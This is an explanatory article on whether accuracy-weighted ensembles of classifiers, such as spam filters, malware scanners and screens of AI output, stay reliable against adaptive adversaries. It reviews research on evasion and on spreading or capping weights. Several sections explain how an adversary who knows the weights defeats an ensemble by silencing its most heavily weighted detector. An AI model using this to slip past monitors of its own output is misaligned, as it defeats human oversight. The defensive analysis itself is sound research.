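# Do accuracy-weighted ensembles of classifiers stay reliable when the adversary adapts?

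## What is an accuracy-weighted ensemble, and what would make it reliable?

An accuracy-weighted ensemble combines the verdicts of several classifiers into one decision, giving more weight to the classifiers that were right more often on past examples. Spam filters and malware scanners often work this way, as do some systems that screen the output of AI models. The usual formula for the weights comes from the theory of group decisions, where several authors proved that no other way of combining independent verdicts makes fewer errors. Their proof treats each classifier's accuracy as fixed, but spammers and malware authors can change it by studying a filter and sending something different.

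A *detector* is a single classifier or rule that marks an item as harmful or harmless. In spam filtering, one detector might look for phrases common in advertisements, and another might check whether the sending server appears on a blocklist. Many detectors first compute a score, a number that is higher for more suspicious emails, and flag the email if the score passes a threshold. The operator tests a detector on *labelled data*, emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The detector's accuracy is the share of those emails it classifies correctly.

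The filter can let a spam message through, which is a missed detection, or mark a legitimate message as spam, which is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Operators therefore usually report both the detection rate (the share of harmful items the filter catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it marks).

### The weighted vote

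An ensemble gives each detector i a weight wᵢ and adds up the weights of the detectors that fire:

mark the email as spam if (sum of wᵢ over the detectors that fire) > t

With equal weights and t at half the total, this is a simple majority vote. Accuracy weighting also requires deciding how much more a detector with 90% accuracy should count than one with 60%.

Bayes' rule supplies it. Take a detector of accuracy p, and suppose for simplicity that it is equally accurate on spam and on legitimate mail. It fires with probability p on spam and with probability 1−p on legitimate mail, so its firing multiplies the odds that the email is spam by p/(1−p). Its silence multiplies them by (1−p)/p. Now suppose that the detectors err independently, meaning that once the true class of the email is known, an error by one detector carries no information about errors by the others. Then the multipliers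 simply multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds of spam) = ln(prior odds) + (sum of wᵢ over firing detectors) − (sum of wᵢ over silent detectors), where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))

This wᵢ is the *log-odds weight*. It is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter makes the fewest errors by marking an email as spam whenever the odds exceed one. This happens when the detectors that fire have more than half of the total weight.

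Real detectors rarely have equal accuracy on the two classes. A detector with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f adds ln(d/f) to the sum when it fires and ln((1−d)/(1−f)) when it does not. The result is the naive Bayes classifier, long a standard tool in spam filtering. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) also writes the weighted form of that classifier as prior log-odds plus one term per feature. It then shows that the difference in log-odds between two versions of a message is exactly the sum of the differences in their terms, because the prior cancels. Each edit therefore changes the total by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the message.

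Economists published the optimality result before spam was a problem. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, reached the same rule independently and found that engineers had known the mathematics since at least 1961, from work on building reliable digital systems out of unreliable parts. Their example applies directly to five detectors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best single detector is right 90% of the time, but a simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time because the three weak detectors can outvote the two strong ones. Log-odds weights raise accuracy to 92.7% by letting the strong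 detectors decide when they agree and the weak ones break the tie when they don't.

Treating some errors as worse than others changes only the threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) valued a correct decision at +1, a missed spam at −1 and, in its mildest setting, a false alarm at −10. A filter using those values should mark an email only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. For the five detectors above, with spam and legitimate mail equally common, this raises the threshold from 2.81 to 3.66, and the ensemble marks an email only if both strong detectors fire. It then catches 81% of spam, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

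### Weights from a finite sample

The operator doesn't know a detector's true accuracy, only that it gave k correct verdicts on m labelled emails. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examined the obvious approach of putting k/m into the formula. A detector that was right on every labelled email then gets infinite weight and alone decides the ensemble's verdict, even if m is small. They also pointed out that no rule for turning counts into weights is best for every possible set of true accuracies.

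One remedy is to start from a prior belief about accuracy. If all accuracies are equally plausible, a detector with k correct verdicts out of m gets the weight ln((k+1)/(m−k+1)), so 10 out of 10 gives 2.40 instead of infinity. Another remedy is the cruder weight k/m − ½, which stays finite but cannot make full use of one outstanding detector. Berend and Kontorovich simulated committees of five. When they drew the true accuracies at random, the plain log-odds weights needed about 60 labelled items per member to outperform the crude ones, more than they had expected, and the weights with a prior outperformed both throughout. For an operator with thousands of labelled emails, this kind of error should be small, provided that those emails resemble future ones.

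### Two assumptions that an adversary breaks

That proviso is strong. In Berend and Kontorovich's model, an expert is as accurate on new items as on the labelled ones. Suppose a spammer rewrites a message so that a detector with 90% measured accuracy no longer fires on it. The detector's weight remains 2.20, so its failure to fire still divides the odds of spam by nine. This is worse than losing the detector, because the ensemble now counts the failure to fire as good evidence that the spam is legitimate.

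The formula also assumes independence, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption of the two they state. Their other assumption, that both answers are equally likely, is easy to correct from data. Independence fails even without an adversary. If three detectors of 80% accuracy all consult the same blocklist, they fire together, and the formula multiplies the odds of spam by 64 when the evidence justifies a factor of 4. All three also miss the same kind of spam. Shapley and Grofman suggested sorting voters into roughly independent blocs, finding the best rule inside each bloc, and weighting the blocs by their accuracy. This works if the operator knows the blocs and they don't change.

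An opponent can create dependence between voters. Shapley and Grofman imagined three voters and an opponent with just enough resources to deceive one of them, though nobody knows which. The other two are right independently, say 90% of the time. Each voter's overall accuracy is then 60%, so all three get equal weights, and the log-odds formula gives a unanimous verdict odds of about 3.4 to 1 of being right. But a unanimous verdict is always wrong, because one of the three voters always is. A majority vote is right 81% of the time, compared with 97% without the opponent. Shapley and Grofman meant the opponent only as a way to illustrate the mathematics, but it is a fair model of a spammer who can get past one detector at a time.

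### Describing the adversary

The *adversary* is whoever wants harmful items to pass and can change them in response to the detectors. How reliable an ensemble remains depends on what the adversary knows, what they can change and what they lose by making each change.

Attackers vary greatly in how much they know about the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Attackers with only query access submit items and see either a confidence score or just a label. For an email ensemble, the most informed spammer knows every weight. A spammer who sees total scores can work out the weights by changing one thing in a message at a time. One who learns only whether a message arrived needs more attempts to get the same information.

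The adversary's possible changes are limited too. A spammer can add innocent words, misspell suspicious ones or switch servers, but the message still has to sell the product. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek modelled this limit with a linear cost function, which multiplies the size of the change to each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They also considered it unrealistic to assume that the adversary already knows the classifier, so they studied an adversary who has to learn about it.

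An adversary can attack at test time or at training time. *Evasion* happens at test time and means changing a harmful item so that one or more detectors miss it, while the detectors and their weights stay the same. *Label poisoning* happens at training time and means corrupting the labelled data from which the operator computes accuracies and weights, for instance by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Clean labels therefore don't protect against evasion. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the first decade of adversarial machine learning, distinguishes attacks by these two times. NIST keeps the distinction and treats control over the labels as a capability that only some poisoning attackers have.

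Adaptation also differs from ordinary drift. In the early 2000s Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objected that researchers generally treated spam as a static classification problem, when real mail streams change over time. Some of that change would happen whatever filter the operator used, as topics and products come and go, but an adversary's changes depend on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues argued that learning methods built for drift are insufficient for this reason, because they let the data change over time but not as "a function of the classifier itself". The difference matters for rules that update the weights as new labels arrive, because every update gives the adversary something new to respond to.

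### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues were the first to formally treat classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier is naive Bayes, in effect an ensemble in which every word is a small detector. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a spam message below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message earns by getting through. Then, for each email that looks legitimate, the classifier adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would have turned into that email, and uses the total to reclassify the email.

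They tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With each false alarm scored at −10, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, plain naive Bayes missed all 481. It raised 2 false alarms in both cases. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware version missed 93 and raised no false alarms. When the adversary had to replace words with synonyms instead, plain naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware version missed 164.

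The plain filter's collapse is better supported than the recovery, although a mailing list on one academic subject probably made innocent words easy to find. The recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows all the other's costs and probabilities, and that the adversary goes on believing it faces the plain filter. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, called the work pioneering but objected to the assumption of common knowledge, which defenders do not have in practice. In their alternative, the defender puts probability distributions over the adversary's aims and beliefs, and uses them to compute how likely each attack is.

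### What reliable means

Overall accuracy would hide most of what happened in that experiment. Naive Bayes got 96.7% of the messages right before the attack and 83.3% afterwards, a figure that sounds tolerable for a filter that had stopped catching spam altogether. The detection rate went from 80% to zero. It needs a fixed false-alarm rate beside it, since a filter can catch everything by blocking everything. The reliability of an ensemble is therefore its detection rate, at a fixed false-alarm rate, after the adversary has responded:

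reliability = P(the ensemble marks A(x) as harmful, given that x is harmful), with t set so that P(the ensemble marks x as harmful, given that x is harmless) = α

Here A(x) is the version of the item an adversary with stated knowledge and a stated budget chooses to send, and α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The five detectors from Shapley and Grofman's example had a detection rate of 81% at α = 1%. Their reliability at the same α is zero against a spammer who can reliably keep either of the strong detectors from flagging a message.

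The figure depends on the attack used to measure it, and a cleverer attack can lower it at any time. NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers have, and that most defences are in use because they appear to work. A longer contest can also lower the figure. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep moving in the word-adding version of their game, they found no equilibrium. Words that the spammers used heavily came to look suspicious, the spammers dropped them, the words began to look innocent again, and the filter's average performance alternated between two values.

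## How much does weighting gain on spam that cannot react?

The best evidence on how much weighting helps comes from recorded mail, where the spam stays the same whatever the filter does. A large 2006 study used such mail to compare weighted and unweighted combinations of 53 spam filters. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, is a useful example of a weighted vote in daily use because its developers publish the weights and the method for setting them.

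### SpamAssassin's scores

SpamAssassin runs several hundred yes/no tests on each message, and each test has a score. According to *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the scores of the tests the message triggers and marks it as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. The developers aimed for about one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages at that setting, but SpamAssassin's manual still describes the default threshold as aggressive and recommends 8.0 or 10.0 to internet providers.

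Anyone can look up SpamAssassin's scores. In a 2024 copy of the score file, addressing the reader as "dear friend" adds 2.577 points to a message's score. A sending server with no reverse DNS name (a name registered for its network address) adds 0.793, and a mildly suspicious rating from the built-in naive Bayes classifier adds 1.5. A message with all three scores 4.870 and gets through. A subject line in capitals would add another 0.5, and the message would be marked as spam.

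The log-odds formula also counts tests that don't fire, while the filter adds nothing for them, but the filter can still reach the same decisions. If a test should add a when it fires and b when it doesn't, the developers can give it the score a − b and subtract b from the threshold.

SpamAssassin departs from the log-odds formula in how it handles overlap between tests. The formula weights each detector separately, whereas SpamAssassin's developers search for the set of scores that together misclassify the fewest messages. As a result, a very accurate test can get a modest score. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* gives the example of the Bayes classifier, whose most confident rating can score lower than a less confident one. Messages with the most confident rating usually trigger many other tests, so they reach the spam threshold anyway.

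The score for a missing reverse DNS name shows the same effect, falling as the filter gains other evidence. The score is 2.399 points on an installation that runs neither the Bayes classifier nor tests that query the network, 1.274 with only the network tests, 1.228 with only the classifier, and 0.793 with both.

### How the developers set the scores

SpamAssassin's developers originally used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate score lists and breeds new ones from those that perform best. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) describes a faster method that uses a single perceptron. The perceptron computes a weighted sum of the tests that fire, turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, compares that number with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This took about 15 seconds of computing time, compared with several hours for the genetic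 algorithm. According to SpamAssassin's instructions for version 3.3.0, the developers went back to the genetic algorithm because the perceptron "acted up" while they were preparing that release.

Both methods need labelled mail. For a full rescoring, the project used about a million messages that volunteers had sorted by hand. About 15 people contributed for version 3.1.0, according to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, and about 7 for version 3.3.0. The project asks recipients to check every label themselves, but otherwise relies largely on trust. The developers then vote on the new scores and adjust them. They also change scores between releases. After the URI_HEX test was "performing terribly" in June 2019, they cut its score from as much as 2.8 to 0.1.

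SpamAssassin also computes scores every night for tests added since the last full rescoring. A 2019 version of its *generate-new-scores* script runs the genetic algorithm on two or three months of spam but seven or eight years of legitimate mail. The developers wanted the scores to reflect current spam, and used the long history of legitimate mail to avoid false alarms. Newer tests that match too little of this mail get a score of zero.

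The arrangement was still in use in 2026. In a status report written after the release of version 4.0.2 in August 2025, SpamAssassin's developers said their rule updates combined hand-written contributions with automated processing of volunteers' mail. Hardin, in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, described a nightly run in April 2026 that stopped because volunteers had supplied only 66,682 legitimate messages and the run required 100,000. No update went out, not even fixes for faulty rules, and Hardin expected the problem to last until the end of the week. He proposed reusing the previous scores whenever this happens.

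### Fifty-three filters on the same mail

SpamAssassin's scores show how developers weight tests in practice, but not how much better the weights perform than an equal vote. Lynam and Cormack's *On-line Spam Filter Fusion* (2006) made that comparison with whole filters instead of single tests. It used the recorded output of 53 filters by 17 organisations, all run in the 2005 spam track of TREC, a US conference that tests search and filtering systems on shared data. The 318,482 messages came from four separate sources. Each filter received the messages in time order, gave each one a score and a yes/no verdict, and then learned the true label before the next message arrived.

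Their main error measure, (1−ROCA)%, doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold. ROCA is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a filter's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The measure equals the percentage of pairs, each with one spam and one legitimate message, in which the filter gives the legitimate message the higher spam score. A value of 0.051 means about one pair in 2,000.

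Lynam and Cormack compared four ways of combining the filters. The simplest was an equal vote, in which a message's score is the share of filters that mark it as spam. In log-odds averaging, each filter's score is first converted to a common scale:

L = ln[(earlier spam with this score or lower + ε) / (earlier legitimate mail with this score or higher + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. If a message scores at least as high as 400 earlier spam messages, and only 2 legitimate messages have scored as high, L is about 5.3. With 200 legitimate messages instead of 2, it would be 0.7. The combined score is the plain average of the L values, so the method assigns no weights, despite its name. A filter that separates the two classes well still has more influence, because it produces larger L values.

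The other two methods learned from the labels how to combine the L values. One was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The other was logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels of earlier messages. Plain logistic regression did badly even with a lot of data. Lynam and Cormack took negative weights as an almost certain sign that it was fitting noise, so they repeatedly removed the filter with the most negative weight until no negative weights were left.

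| Method | Full (92,189 messages) | Mr X (49,086) | S B (7,006) | T M (170,201) | All four | Spam missed at 0.1% false alarms, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.231 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 3.78% |
| Equal vote | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.028 | 1.66% |
| Log-odds averaging | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.193 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 1.78% |
| Support vector machine | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.055 | 0.017 | 1.29% |
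| Logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 1.20% |

All columns but the last give (1−ROCA)%, and lower is better in every column. Every combination beat the best single filter on every corpus, even though Lynam and Cormack chose that filter in hindsight, which no operator can do. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, most of the gain came from combining the filters rather than from learning weights. The equal vote reduced missed spam from 3.78% to 1.66%, and logistic regression reduced it further to 1.20%. The learned weights look better on (1−ROCA)%, where logistic regression more than halved the equal vote's error.

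That comparison overstates the effect of the weights, because logistic regression also used the filters' scores while the vote used only their verdicts. Log-odds averaging is a fairer baseline, since it uses the same scores without learned weights. Logistic regression missed about a third less spam than log-odds averaging and ranked 40% fewer pairs in the wrong order.

Lynam and Cormack also tried weighting each yes/no verdict by its log likelihood ratio, as naive Bayes does, which is much closer to the log-odds weights of the theory. In preliminary tests this was only marginally better than the equal vote, and they did not pursue it. They published no figures for it, so the result deserves less confidence than those in the table.

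A likely reason for the small gain is that the filters did not err independently. Some groups had entered up to four filters each, and two of the 53 were combinations of others. Logistic regression can correct for such overlap because it sets all the weights together. When Lynam and Cormack used it to select small sets of filters on the Mr X corpus, none of the sets included the most accurate filter. The sets also left out many other strong filters and included weaker ones, presumably because the weaker ones made different mistakes.

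### How many labels the weights need

The S B corpus is the exception to the ranking. The equal vote had an error of 0.115 there (95% interval 0.071 to 0.184), compared with 0.166 for logistic regression (0.057 to 0.483), so the difference could easily be chance. Lynam and Cormack traced the difference to one extreme point on the ROC curve. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, logistic regression did better, missing 5.55% of spam compared with 10.5% for the vote, though these intervals also overlap.

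Still, learned weights are likely to struggle on a small corpus such as S B, which contained only 775 spam messages. If one filter misses 2% of spam and another 3%, they would miss about 16 and 23 of those messages, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. On the 19,516 spam messages of the T M corpus, they would miss about 390 and 585, which leaves little doubt about which is better. Berend and Kontorovich's figure of 60 labelled items per member came from simulated committees with widely varying accuracies, and good spam filters are much harder to tell apart. Logistic regression also has to estimate up to 53 weights at once, for filters that often make the same mistakes.

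An equal vote has no weights to estimate, and it benefits from the thresholds that each filter's developers had already chosen. Lynam and Cormack concluded that a simple vote seems safest until there are reliable estimates of how far to trust each filter. Their logistic regression gave all filters equal weight for the first 100 messages, then recomputed the weights at growing intervals.

Weights learned on one person's mail also worked on other people's mail. Lynam and Cormack used the Mr X or S B corpus to select groups of filters and set their weights, then tested the groups on the Full and T M corpora. Every group, including those of only two filters, had a lower error than the best single filter on the same corpus, although some of the smaller groups' gains were not statistically significant. The 23 filters selected on Mr X had an error of 0.007 on Full and 0.047 on T M, compared with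 0.019 and 0.135 for the best single filter.

The 14 filters selected on S B did almost as well by this measure, with errors of 0.008 and 0.049. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, they missed 5.50% of the spam in T M, while an equal vote of all the filters missed 4.91%. The 23 filters selected on Mr X missed 3.84%. Mr X has about 40,000 spam messages to learn from, so the difference is consistent with good weights needing many labels, but the two groups of filters also differed in size.

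### What recorded mail leaves out

Lynam and Cormack ran the combinations on outputs that the filters had already produced. Spammers had written every message in the four corpora before any of these combinations existed. Some may have designed their messages to get past one of the individual filters, since several were open source, but none could test messages against the combined filter and revise them. Logistic regression therefore missed 1.20% of spam from senders who had no chance to adapt to it.

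The tests on other people's mail show that the weights still work when the recipient changes, but the spammers in the second corpus knew no more about the combined filter than those in the first. Testing on messages in time order captures only ordinary drift, not spammers' reactions to the filter. The filters also learned the true label of every message immediately, whereas many real users never report the spam they receive.

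SpamAssassin's developers have set at least one score with the spammers' reaction in mind. SPF lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Passing this check lowers a message's spam score by only 0.001 points. In a comment in the score file, the developers explain that they kept the reward minimal because a larger one would probably lead more spammers to set up valid SPF records. They could not have learned this score from recorded mail, since it depends on what spammers would do if the reward were larger.

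## Why does it pay to evade the most trusted detector?

An adversary who can get past only a few detectors gains most by choosing the ones with the largest weights. Suppose that all the weights are positive, and write S(x) for the total weight of the detectors that fire on an item x. The ensemble blocks x if S(x) exceeds the threshold t. If the adversary rewrites x so that k of those detectors no longer fire, the score falls by at most the sum of their weights. No k detectors weigh more than the k heaviest, so

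S(x) − S(x′) ≤ w₍₁₎ + w₍₂₎ + … + w₍ₖ₎

Here x′ is the rewritten item, and w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the weights in descending order. The score falls by the full amount if the k detectors with the largest weights all fired on the original item and the rewriting sets off no others.

The bound also guarantees that if S(x) exceeds t by more than the sum of the k largest weights, the ensemble blocks the item whichever k detectors the adversary silences. This condition is hard to meet when a few detectors hold most of the weight. With ten equally weighted detectors, silencing one removes a tenth of the total weight. If one of the ten holds half the total, silencing it removes half, and an ensemble that needs more than half the total weight to block an item can then block nothing.

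Some ensembles give negative weights to detectors for signs of legitimacy, such as words common in ordinary mail. The adversary can then also lower the score by making those detectors fire. The same bound holds if w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the largest weights in absolute value.

### One evasion against five detectors

An ensemble might combine five independent detectors that catch 95, 80, 75, 70 and 70% of harmful items. Their log-odds weights are 2.94, 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.85. The ensemble blocks an item when the detectors that flag it have a combined weight above 3.56, which is half of the total.

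If the 95% detector fires, any one of the others is enough to pass 3.56. At least one of them fires with probability 1 − (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.9955. If the 95% detector misses the item, the other four together weigh only 4.18, so losing even the lightest of them leaves too little. All four must fire, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.294. The detection rate is therefore

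0.95 × 0.9955 + 0.05 × 0.294 = 96.0%

With equal weights, three of the five detectors must fire. If the 95% detector fires, at least two of the other four must join it, which has probability 0.943. If it misses, at least three of the four must fire, which has probability 0.7175. The detection rate is

0.95 × 0.943 + 0.05 × 0.7175 = 93.2%

If the adversary finds a trick that always gets past the 95% detector and the operator doesn't change the weights, the log-odds ensemble catches 29.4% of harmful items and the equal vote catches 71.8%. The same calculation for each of the other detectors gives the following detection rates.

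| Detector the adversary evades | Log-odds weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| The 95% detector | 29.4% | 71.8% |
| The 80% detector | 92.9% | 78.3% |
| The 75% detector | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| Either 70% detector | 93.6% | 82.4% |

The log-odds weights do better in every row but one. If the adversary picked one of the five detectors to evade at random, the average detection rate would be 80.5% with log-odds weights and 79.0% with an equal vote. The weighted ensemble is fragile only against someone who knows, or can guess, which detector has the most weight. Evading that detector also helps the adversary most in an equal vote, but the gain is much smaller.

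Part of the equal vote's advantage comes from a higher false-alarm rate. If each detector is as accurate on harmless items as on harmful ones, the equal vote blocks 6.8% of harmless items and the log-odds ensemble blocks 4.0%. Lowering the log-odds ensemble's threshold from 3.56 to 3.3 raises its false-alarm rate to 6.0%. With the 95% detector evaded, the log-odds ensemble then catches 54.6% of harmful items, up from 29.4% but still 17 points below the equal vote. The example assumes that the trick affects only one detector, and a trick that fooled two would do more damage to either ensemble.

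### Spreading the weight

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, found no clear theoretical or empirical support for the argument, often made by designers, that an ensemble is safer than a single detector because the adversary has to defeat several. They cited contrary evidence from biometric systems that check several traits, where an impostor could get in by faking just one.

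Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already tried to make classifiers less dependent on their strongest features. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, they trained a classifier against an imaginary opponent who deletes from each training item the K features that contribute most to the correct decision. In a small artificial test with 20 features, they made one feature much more informative than the others. As they deleted it from a growing share of the test items, the error rate of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while that of their classifier stayed roughly constant.

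Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading a classifier's weights as evenly as possible across features. They reasoned that an adversary who knows the most informative features can change just those, and spammers can often guess them. If the classifier relies less on its strongest features and more on its weak ones, the spammer has to change more of the message. The classifier may lose some accuracy on ordinary mail, so the operator has to decide how much to give up.

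One of their methods, called averaging, trains several linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and then averages their weights. When a subset leaves out a strong feature, the classifier has to separate spam from legitimate mail using weaker features, so it gives them larger weights. The average is a single set of weights, so the finished filter runs as fast as one trained in the usual way.

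Kolcz and Teo measured how concentrated a set of weights is by the share of the total that the k largest weights hold:

F(k) = (sum of the k largest absolute weights) / (sum of all absolute weights)

This is the bound from the start of the section, expressed as a fraction of the total weight. Biggio and colleagues condensed it into one number, the *weight evenness* E. For n detectors,

E = (2/(n − 1)) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

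If one detector has all the weight, every F(k) is 1 and E is 0. If all the weights are equal, F(k) is k/n and E is 1. For the five detectors above, the log-odds weights give F values of 0.41, 0.61, 0.76, 0.88 and 1. These add up to 3.66, so E = (2/4) × (5 − 3.66) = 0.67.

Those weights allowed one evasion to reduce the detection rate from 96.0% to 29.4%, even though their evenness was 0.67. E averages over every possible number of evasions, from one to all n, but a real adversary may manage only a few. The first few values of F matter more than E against such an adversary.

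### SpamAssassin's own weights under attack

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on SpamAssassin, using a TREC collection of 75,419 emails from April to July 2007, about two thirds of them spam. About half of SpamAssassin's tests never fired on these emails, which left 549. The researchers trained the filter's built-in text classifier on the first 10,000 emails, then trained logistic regression and a support vector machine on the next 20,000 to set new weights for the tests. They compared these weights with SpamAssassin's defaults on the following 20,000.

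Their performance score was the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%, which has a maximum of 0.1. Dividing the score by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over that range.

In the worst-case attack, the spammer knows every weight and can change the result of any test. The spammer works from the heaviest weight to the lightest, up to the permitted number of changes. Tests that fired and have positive weights are switched off, and tests that did not fire and have negative weights are switched on. Biggio and colleagues recomputed the performance score for each number of changes.

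| How the weights were set | Weight evenness E | Score without attack (maximum 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's defaults | 0.601 | 0.0974 |
| Logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.0984 |
| Support vector machine | 0.147 | 0.0983 |
| Logistic regression, average of 20 random subsets | 0.287 | 0.0977 |
| Support vector machine, average of 20 random subsets | 0.434 | 0.0968 |

Each random subset in the table contained 30% of the tests. Without an attack, the default weights had an average detection rate of 97.4%, one percentage point below logistic regression. In the worst case, they performed much better than either set of learned weights.

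The learned weights were uneven because only nine of the 549 tests separated spam from legitimate mail very well. All nine report the text classifier's output, and the learning methods probably gave them most of the weight. A spammer who neutralised them would remove much of the evidence against a message. SpamAssassin's developers had adjusted their weights by hand because they did not trust the ones a learning algorithm produced. Biggio and colleagues concluded that this tuning favoured robustness over accuracy on ordinary mail.

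The comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading the weight evenly, since the default weights also came from different data and human judgement. The researchers also altered the recorded test results directly instead of writing new spam, and did not check whether anyone could write an email that would produce the altered results.

### Flattening weights with random subsets

A fairer comparison keeps the data and the learning algorithm the same and changes only how evenly the weights are spread. Biggio and colleagues did this with the random subspace method, an established ensemble method that is almost identical to Kolcz and Teo's averaging. They trained 5, 10 or 20 classifiers, each on a random 30, 50 or 80% of the tests, and averaged the weights.

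A random 30% of the 549 tests includes fewer than three of the nine strong ones on average. Some classifiers therefore received little of the text classifier's output and had to give more weight to other tests. With 20 such classifiers, the evenness of the support vector machine's weights rose from 0.147 to 0.434. With subsets of 80%, which usually contained most of the strong tests, it rose only to 0.207.

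The flatter weights were almost always more robust to the worst-case attack than the weights from a single classifier. When the spammer could make many changes, the flatter weights did as well as SpamAssassin's defaults and sometimes better. This supports Kolcz and Teo's proposal more strongly than the good performance of the defaults alone. The loss in ordinary accuracy depended on the settings. Without an attack, the support vector machine's average detection rate fell from 98.3% to 96.8% with 20 subsets of 30%, and to 95.2% with 10 subsets of the same size.

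Random subsets did not always help. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained text classifiers in which each of 20,000 words was a feature. The weights were more even to begin with, scoring 0.309 for logistic regression and 0.233 for the support vector machine. Using only five subsets of 30% lowered logistic regression's evenness to 0.258 and did not make it more robust. More or larger subsets made the support vector machine's weights slightly more even but never improved its robustness.

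Bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the emails instead of a random subset of the features, showed the opposite pattern. It made both text classifiers more robust but barely changed evenness or robustness on SpamAssassin's tests. Biggio and colleagues suggested that random subsets work better when a few features dominate, because they remove those features from some classifiers. Bagging gives every classifier all the features, so the dominant ones keep most of the weight.

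### When the adversary doesn't know the weights

Spreading weight evenly across detectors is much less useful against an adversary who has to guess which detectors matter. Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack with two less informed spammers. The partly informed spammer started from the correct ranking of the tests with randomly chosen pairs swapped, where the number of pairs was half the number of tests. The uninformed spammer worked through the tests in random order.

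Spammers who knew more had to change far fewer words. A fully informed spammer could reduce the performance of the logistic regression text classifier from 0.0994 to 0.08 by changing fewer than 20 words. A partly informed spammer needed to change more than 60, and an uninformed one more than 400.

The learned SpamAssassin weights were about as robust as the defaults against the partly informed spammer and more robust against the uninformed one. The five-detector example suggests that this is because a spammer choosing at random among 549 tests will usually pick ones with little weight in an uneven ensemble, while in an even ensemble every change weakens the filter.

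So which result applies depends on what spammers can learn. SpamAssassin's scores are public, so a spammer can rank the tests exactly, which makes the worst-case ranking realistic. The spammer must still be able to change the results of the most heavily weighted tests without ruining the message, which was an assumption of the simulated attack. An operator who keeps the weights secret has less reason to give up accuracy for more even weights, as long as outsiders can't work out which detectors matter by experimenting or using common sense.

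### Capping weights in malware detection

Random subsets flatten the weights only indirectly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, put a limit on each weight instead. They started from the fall in the classifier's score per changed feature, and showed that for K changes

(fall in score) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|, with k = K

If an attacker makes K changes, the average fall in the score per change is at most the average of the K largest weights, which is at most the largest weight. Limiting the largest weight therefore limits the average damage per change, however many changes the attacker makes. A capped support vector machine does this by keeping every weight between a fixed lower and upper limit while minimising the usual training error.

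The test used Drebin, an Android malware detector that looks for features such as requested permissions, calls to system functions and web addresses in the code. The data included 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, and the classifiers used the 10,000 most informative features. In the strongest attack, the adversary knew every weight and changed the most useful features first. At a false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the standard support vector machine's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes. The version with capped weights fell to 60% only after fifteen.

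The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard version, 0.5 in the capped one, and 1 in an ensemble of 50 classifiers trained on random subsets of both the apps and the features. Without an attack, the ensemble had the highest detection rate, above 96%, and the capped classifier was only slightly less accurate. Both the gain from capping and the small loss of accuracy are consistent with the SpamAssassin results, although the data and the type of harmful item are different.

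Extra changes matter because each one can break the malware. An attacker can usually add a permission or some unused code safely, but removing a system call may stop the app from working. Some attackers may therefore be unable to evade a classifier that forces fifteen changes instead of two. Such a classifier also has to use many features, including redundant ones, which Demontis and colleagues described as a trade-off between security and a compact model.

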